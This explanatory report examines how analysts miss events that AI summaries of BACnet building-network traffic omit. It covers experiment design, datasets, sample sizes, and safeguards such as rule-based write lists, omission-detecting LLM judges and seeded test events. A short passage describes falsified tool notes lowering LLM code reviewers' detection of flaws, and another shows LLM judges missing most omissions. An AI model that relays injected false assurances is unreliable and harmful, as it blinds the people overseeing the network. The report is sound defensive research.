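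Real attacks are probably much rarer than 5 percent of what an analyst sees, as Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants handle 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the lowest rate. They call this a "prevalence paradox", in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation stops more of them. A better summary might have the same effect, because its omissions would be rarer.

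*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), the experiment that used *Cry Wolf*, found no clear drop in detection when real attacks were rarer. Half of the alarms were false for one group of 25 people, and 86 percent were false for a second group of 26. In both groups, the typical participant escalated about 85 percent of the real attacks. The second group took about 40 percent longer, and only a third of the typical participant's escalations were correct, compared with 80 percent in the first group. But 14 percent of the second group's alarms were still real attacks, and the paper suggests that detection may suffer only when attacks are much rarer.

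The decline in detection over time is also less certain than the effect of rarity. Hundreds of laboratory studies have found that people detect less the longer they monitor, but *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* found little change in a task that required thought. Investigating a building's traffic may be closer to that task than to watching a scrolling list with three seconds to react.

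Another reason the experiment needs a rare event is that if every capture contained an unwanted write, analysts would soon learn to filter for writes, whatever the summary contained. The results would then come from analysts who expect an attack every night. It is far more realistic to have three such packets in five shifts of 100,000 packets each, or 0.0006 percent of the traffic.

### Choosing the traffic

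No public BACnet dataset is ready to use, but several could supply the background traffic. Moosavi, Asgari and Kamel (2024) describe what may be the most suitable one in *Developing a comprehensive BACnet attack dataset*. They took real readings from the heating and cooling equipment of a campus in Singapore and had simulated controllers send them over a network as BACnet packets. One of the six public capture files holds 24.4 million entries from about 54 hours of normal traffic. At that rate, an eight-hour shift would contain about 3.6 million entries, so researchers would have to shorten the shift or accept a harder search than in the example.

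The attacks in these files are less suitable. In one, the chiller's controller reports a water temperature 4 to 5°C too high. In another, it reports running pumps as off and stopped pumps as on. These captures cover about 19 and 25 hours, but the experiment needs a brief event in an otherwise normal night. Manzella and Hastings also point out that the files don't label individual packets as normal or malicious. Researchers could avoid both problems by inserting the three writes into the normal traffic themselves.

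Tonejc and colleagues used this method to test detection software. They added artificial anomalies, including unwanted writes, to files of 100,000 records from their laboratory's network. Even their lowest setting, 0.1 percent, put 100 anomalous packets in each file, more than 30 times as many as in the example shift. Their recordings are private, but others can copy the method.

A simulated building like Manzella and Hastings's would give researchers more control. Their simulation labels every packet, never produces the same day twice, and includes the evening burst of legitimate writes. To save time, it compresses each hour of the building's schedule into one minute when generating normal traffic, but keeps the ordinary spacing between packets. An eight-hour night would therefore contain only eight minutes' worth of packets, so researchers would have to run the simulation at normal speed.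 The building has only a controller and four other devices, so its traffic might also be too easy to search.

*A Dataset of Cyber-Induced Mechanical Faults on Buildings* (Balamurugan, Granda and colleagues, 2023) provides eight fault scenarios and normal data for three seasons. According to its catalog page, the dataset includes network data, but Manzella and Hastings report that it contains readings from the building's equipment and no network traffic. Researchers would need to check the files and, if they contain no traffic, might have to turn the readings into packets, as Moosavi and colleagues did.

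### How many analysts?

With one event per person, each analyst contributes a single yes or no, so the experiment needs many people. Researchers usually plan for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the expected size, and for a 5 percent chance of a false positive when there is no difference. For two groups of equal size with detection rates p₁ and p₂, whose average is p, the standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

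n = [1.96·√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For 30 and 6 percent, the average is 18 percent, and the formula gives:

n = (1.96 × 0.543 + 0.84 × 0.516)² ÷ 0.24² ≈ 39

Other comparisons need more people or fewer:

| Comparison | Without a summary | With a summary | Analysts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the packets when the summary omits the event | 50% | 10% | about 20 |
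| Catches an event that the summary omits | 30% | 6% | about 39 |
| Catches an event that the tool reports one time in ten | 30% | 15% | about 121 |
| Catches an omitted event that is hard to spot | 10% | 2% | about 138 |

The summary cuts detections by four fifths in both the second and last rows, but the last row requires more than three times as many analysts because so few of them catch the event even without a summary. Researchers should therefore run a small trial first to find an event that a reasonable share of unaided analysts can spot.

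Three groups of 39 would require 117 analysts, many more than the 18 who took part in the Google study or the seven who rated PAIEL. The group whose summary includes the writes could be smaller, because detecting a rise from 30 to 95 percent would take far fewer people. But analysts from the same SOC share habits and talk to each other, so the study would need more analysts in total.

Students are easier to recruit than working analysts. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* used university volunteers and defends this on the grounds that novices often do the first sorting of alarms in real SOCs. It also cites research in which knowledge of the particular network improved decisions more than general expertise did. Students who had never seen BACnet traffic might not recognize the three writes even with the packets in front of them, so they would need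 time to learn how the building normally behaves.

Comparing how often analysts search the packets requires only about 40 people in total. A few SOCs could together test whether an incomplete summary reduces searching before anyone recruits enough analysts to measure the effect on missed events.

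## Which safeguards help people catch what a summary omits?

A SOC that already uses summaries can add safeguards without waiting for such an experiment. Some show the analyst the omitted event by another route, and others make the analyst more likely to search the packets. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and laboratories, since no known study has tested any of them on analysts who read summaries of BACnet traffic.

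### A list compiled by ordinary code

The simplest safeguard is to have an ordinary program search the whole capture and list fixed categories of traffic beside the summary. The list could show every write command, every sender not seen in the past month, and every write with an unusually high priority. In the example night shift, the three ventilation writes at 5:40 a.m. would appear twice, as writes and as messages from a new sender. The program can include them all because it doesn't have to keep the list short or judge what is important.

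The list should also count what the summary doesn't describe. A count for each type of message is more useful than a single total, which would always be large because a few paragraphs can never describe more than a handful of 100,000 packets individually. Suppose there were 43 write requests during the night, and the summary covers only the 40 routine ones the controller made. The list could then show "43 write requests, 40 described, 3 not described". The summarizing tool has to record which packets each sentence refers to so that the program can do this subtraction.

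Rule-based intrusion detection can supply much of such a list. In *Specification Mining for Intrusion Detection in Networked Control Systems*, Caselli, Zambon and colleagues describe a BACnet detector that takes its rules from documents about the building's own devices. It first monitors the traffic to identify each device and its role, then looks up the device's documents. Manufacturers publish a statement of the objects and services that a device supports, and building operators often keep configuration files with the permitted values. If a file requires a value to stay below 5.0, the detector turns that into a rule and checks the traffic against it.

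Caselli and colleagues studied two real networks, at the University of Twente and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for more than two months. The detector found control mistakes and potentially dangerous misconfigurations. Esquivel-Vargas, Caselli and Peter (2017) then fully automated the process in *Automatic deployment of specification-based intrusion detection in the BACnet Protocol*, using the technical documents that certified BACnet devices must have.

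Such a detector works independently of the language model, so it can catch an event that the summary omits. But it needs electronic documents and unencrypted traffic, and it can check only messages that pass the point where it is connected, which at Berkeley meant one building. Checking values against documented limits also catches only those outside the limits. A fresh-air setting of 10 percent is probably within the permitted range, so the three writes might stand out only because their sender is unfamiliar. If the attacker had taken over the facility manager's workstation, the sender would be familiar too.

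Graveto and colleagues designed an inexpensive probe that monitors both the wiring between building devices and the ordinary computer network. The design could support BACnet, but they built and tested it only for KNX, another building protocol.

The programmer also has to decide what counts as a write. Some devices in Caselli and colleagues' study used ConfirmedPrivateTransfer, a BACnet service that runs a manufacturer's own routines on another device. A list of only WriteProperty requests would omit any setting changed this way. It would also omit DeleteObject requests, which an attacker could use to remove part of a controller's configuration. On a busy evening, the list might also be too long to read. The program could group writes that match the usual evening pattern, but the group would then hide any unwanted write that resembled the pattern.

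Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, provide a reason to show the list directly to the analyst rather than let a language model choose what to mention from it. They asked language models to find security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from a code-analysis tool, some of which they had falsified. False notes that a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, though not in every model. False notes that an existing check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, often because the model looked for the check and found it. Similarly, a model that receives the false assurance "no unusual writes" from a detector might repeat it.

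The list could also reassure the analyst too much. In a small preliminary test, one of Liu and Gao's models correctly judged 10 of 30 pairs of flawed and repaired code without notes, but only five or six when given the notes as a checklist, because it declared more of the code safe after working through the items. People may not behave like this model, but an analyst who has finished a checklist could also feel that the job is done.

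### Links from statements to packets

Some tools link each statement in a summary to its source packet, which should make false statements easier to catch because analysts don't have to search for the packet. An event that the summary omits has no statement to link, so no link points analysts to it.

The best test of a tool with such links comes from Duke University's hospitals. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, describes an AI tool that searches a patient's whole record and cites the source of each claim. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff each completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. They used Scout for five tasks and the ordinary record system for the other five, in random order, and the researchers asked them to verify their work with Scout. Senior doctors then scored the results without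 knowing which tool the participants had used.

| Outcome | Record system alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 9.7 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Workload, as rated by participants (0–100) | 32.8 | 24.1 |
| Completeness (0–10) | baseline | 0.84 points higher |
| Accuracy (0–10) | baseline | 0.20 points higher, within chance |
| Relevance (0–10) | baseline | 0.05 points higher, within chance |

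Staff using Scout finished 37.6 percent faster and left out less than when they searched the record themselves. The researchers had planned only to test whether completeness got worse, so they treat the improvement as suggestive. It is still good evidence that an AI tool can reduce omissions in the finished work, even if the tool sometimes omits things itself.

The trial can't show whether the links helped, because nobody used a version of Scout without them. Gao and colleagues also do not report how often participants opened a source, and they leave a detailed analysis of omission and commission errors to future work.

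The participants also had a form to fill in for each case. An empty field shows that something is missing, but a free-form night summary has no fields to leave empty. A SOC could require every summary to include a line such as "Writes from new senders", even when the answer is "none". An omission would then appear as a false "none", which the analyst could check with a single search.

### Automatic omission detectors

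Another safeguard is a second program that compares the summary with its source and reports what is missing. The obvious way is to ask a language model whether the summary left out anything important. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They corrected each note against the transcript, then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. The judge, a language model, read the transcript and a note and looked for problems.

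The researchers measured how often the judge rated a flawed copy below the corrected note, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Even 0.63 overstates the judge's usefulness, because a hospital has no corrected note to compare against. Given a single note, none of the eight versions could reliably tell whether it omitted something.

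Fox and colleagues suggest that a false statement gives the model something specific to look up in the transcript, while the question "Is anything missing?" does not. They found that rewording the question or asking it eight times helped little, which fits this explanation. In Shin's radiology test, the second model caught every omitted emergency, but its task was easier because the source texts were short and stated the emergency explicitly.

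The model was better at detecting omissions when the researchers had it first list the facts in the transcript, then check the note for each one.

| Method | Flagged notes with an omission | Wrongly flagged complete notes |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge that scored notes from 0 to 10 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in a single request | 36.9% | 6.2% |

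The single request cost roughly a tenth as much per note as the separate checks. Both methods missed most omissions, and failed when the note still stated the fact under another heading. Other models may do better. A judge from Google's Gemini family, which did not list facts first, flagged about 20 percent of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6 percent of the complete ones.

People may not be much better at this. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, finding omissions about as often as false statements. The task was different, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a SOC can't assume a human reviewer would catch what the detector misses.

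How useful a detector is also depends on how rare omissions are. In the earlier example, something important happens on one night in 20 and the summary omits a quarter of these events, so about 12.5 of every 1,000 summaries hide one. If the separate checks worked as well on BACnet summaries as on medical notes, the results would be:

correct alerts: 12.5 × 0.246 ≈ 3

false alerts: 987.5 × 0.027 ≈ 27

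Only one alert in ten would be correct. That is tolerable if each alert names the missing event, as alerts from the separate checks do, because the analyst can look it up quickly. The single request would find between four and five of the hidden events but raise about 61 false alerts.

For BACnet traffic, ordinary code could list every write, and a language model could then check whether the summary mentions each one. The model would not have to read 100,000 packets, but the check would miss any omitted fact that was not on the list.

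The list also has to distinguish important facts from trivial ones. Lin and colleagues' detector, OmitEHR, estimates importance with a small model trained on notes and doctor-written summaries from 5,000 hospital admissions. The notes contained 2.9 million sentences, and the model learned to predict which ones a doctor's summary would reflect. For a new patient, OmitEHR picks the 100 sentences with the highest predicted importance. A language model then checks whether the AI summary covers them, and OmitEHR lists any that are missing.

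The two doctors in the review described earlier did not know which method had produced each suggestion. At least one doctor confirmed the suggestion in 56 percent of cases for OmitEHR, compared with 33 percent when a general-purpose language model judged importance instead. Both doctors confirmed it in 28 percent of cases for OmitEHR and 7 percent for the alternative. OmitEHR took less than 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary.

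These figures measure how many of the suggestions were right, but not how many omissions OmitEHR missed. On average, its top 100 sentences included only about half of the sentences that the doctors' summaries reflected. Some of the other half may have repeated facts from the top 100, but OmitEHR would never check a fact that appeared only outside the top 100.

A SOC would need a large archive of human-written reports to train a similar detector, and the detector would repeat the writers' oversights. If analysts had rarely noticed unwanted writes, the detector would learn to treat such writes as something a report can leave out.

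A SOC could also use COVERAGE-TRACE, Karkehabadi and colleagues' method of altering one chosen fact in the source. In the BACnet example, a tester could change the last ventilation setting in a text record of the night from 10 to 90 percent. A language model then scores the same summary against both records:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Here S is the summary, X is the original source, X′ is the altered source, and ℓ is the average log probability of the summary's tokens. A large Δ suggests that the summary mentions the 10 percent setting, and a Δ near zero suggests that it doesn't.

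The method was tested on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary included a chosen fact and the other omitted it. With up to three alterations per fact, the method rated a summary with the omission as more suspicious than one without it in 76 to 83 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. The best method that did not alter the source did so in 64 percent.

However, rewording the source without changing its meaning also affected the likelihood. When the researchers subtracted this effect from a version with one alteration, its score fell from 71–78 percent to 59–62 percent. Part of the original result therefore came from matching words rather than facts.

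A SOC that already knows about the three writes can show them to the analyst directly. COVERAGE-TRACE therefore seems better suited to evaluating a summarizing tool before purchase than to checking its output every morning.

### Changes to the analyst's routine

A SOC could also ask analysts to form their own judgment before they read the summary. Liu and Gao cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to decide before seeing it. In a hiring experiment that Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues cite, people who reviewed the applicants before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions, though this doesn't show that they missed less.

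Judging 100,000 packets before reading the summary would take an analyst most of the time that the summary saves. It would be more practical for the analyst to read the fixed list, write down anything that needs follow-up, and only then open the summary. This would take a few minutes per shift, but nobody appears to have tested it.

Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and tells screeners whether they caught them. A SOC could similarly insert artificial writes into a copy of the night's capture, keep them out of the summary, and tell the analyst about them at the end of the shift. This would probably help because it makes important events less rare and lets analysts experience a miss, which made the Berlin students more watchful while their aid was silent. No known study has tried it with AI summaries.

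The main drawback would be the time it takes. Analysts wouldn't know which captures contained a test, so they would have to search all of them, which would take ten hours over 20 shifts at half an hour per search. Analysts might also learn to recognize the artificial writes and search only for those. The SOC would have to keep the test commands off the live network and be ready to explain the test before an analyst calls out an engineer.

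Random checks are cheaper, but they work only if the SOC draws them from the right packets. In the earlier example, an analyst who read 1,000 random packets had a 3 percent chance of seeing one of the three ventilation writes. Suppose instead that a busy day's capture contains 600 writes, including the three, and the analyst checks 60 of them at random. The chance of seeing at least one of the three is:

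1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent

The analyst would still have to recognize the write as suspicious, and would miss all three on most such days. If there are only 43 writes, as on the example night, reading them all makes more sense.

### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

The easiest safeguard to add is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes, or to tell them that they are responsible for the decision. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested both messages on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers had planted three wrong ratings per job, which participants could discover only by opening an applicant's details.

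One group received a warning that such systems make errors and that checking was essential. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about it. A control group received only basic instructions.

| Measure | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
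| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on the most detailed level, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning increased checking on some measures but not most, and it did not significantly improve decisions. But people who received it rated their decisions higher than the control group rated theirs. A SOC that puts "AI can make mistakes" above every summary could make its analysts more confident without helping them catch more omissions. The message about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or decisions.

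All three groups already chose correctly for more than four of the five applicants on average, so there was little room for improvement. Participants who opened more of the applicants' details also tended to choose better, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Kupfer and colleagues cite an earlier flight simulation in which making people answerable for their overall performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias. Participants in any experiment may also expect someone to evaluate them, which would weaken the effect of an extra reminder.

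The experiment also showed some participants one overall percentage for each applicant and others separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw separate ratings spent longer on the overview but did not check the details more or choose better. Analysts may therefore spend longer reading a slightly longer summary without going on to check the packets.

### Official guidance

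In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries advise organizations that use AI with control systems in critical infrastructure. They warn that people who rely too much on AI may miss critical safety information if the AI misses it, which describes an omission error without using the term. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such systems.

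The agencies' table of risks lists only staff education as a remedy for dependence on AI. Their more detailed advice includes clear procedures and training in checking AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or a person's own senses. In the ventilation example, an analyst could look at an independent airflow sensor or ask someone on the affected floor. Neither check depends on the summary or the capture. But a SOC would need to make such checks routine, since an analyst who has read a reassuring summary has no particular reason to ask about that floor.

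In non-binding guidance, CISA and its partners also advise buyers to require suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and to keep control of when AI features are active. A SOC could use the same negotiations to ask for the tool's event recall on unwanted writes, meaning the share of those writes that its summaries report.

The European Union's AI Act is binding and explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

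A tool that only summarizes traffic for security analysts probably falls outside these duties. The listed uses include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the law.

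The answer could change if the same tool also warned engineers about failing equipment, because its purpose would no longer be solely cybersecurity. It would still have to count as a safety component of critical infrastructure, which is unlikely in an ordinary office block but possible in a district heating plant. Even there, a supplier that only warned users about automation bias would be using much the same measure that did not improve the recruiters' choices.
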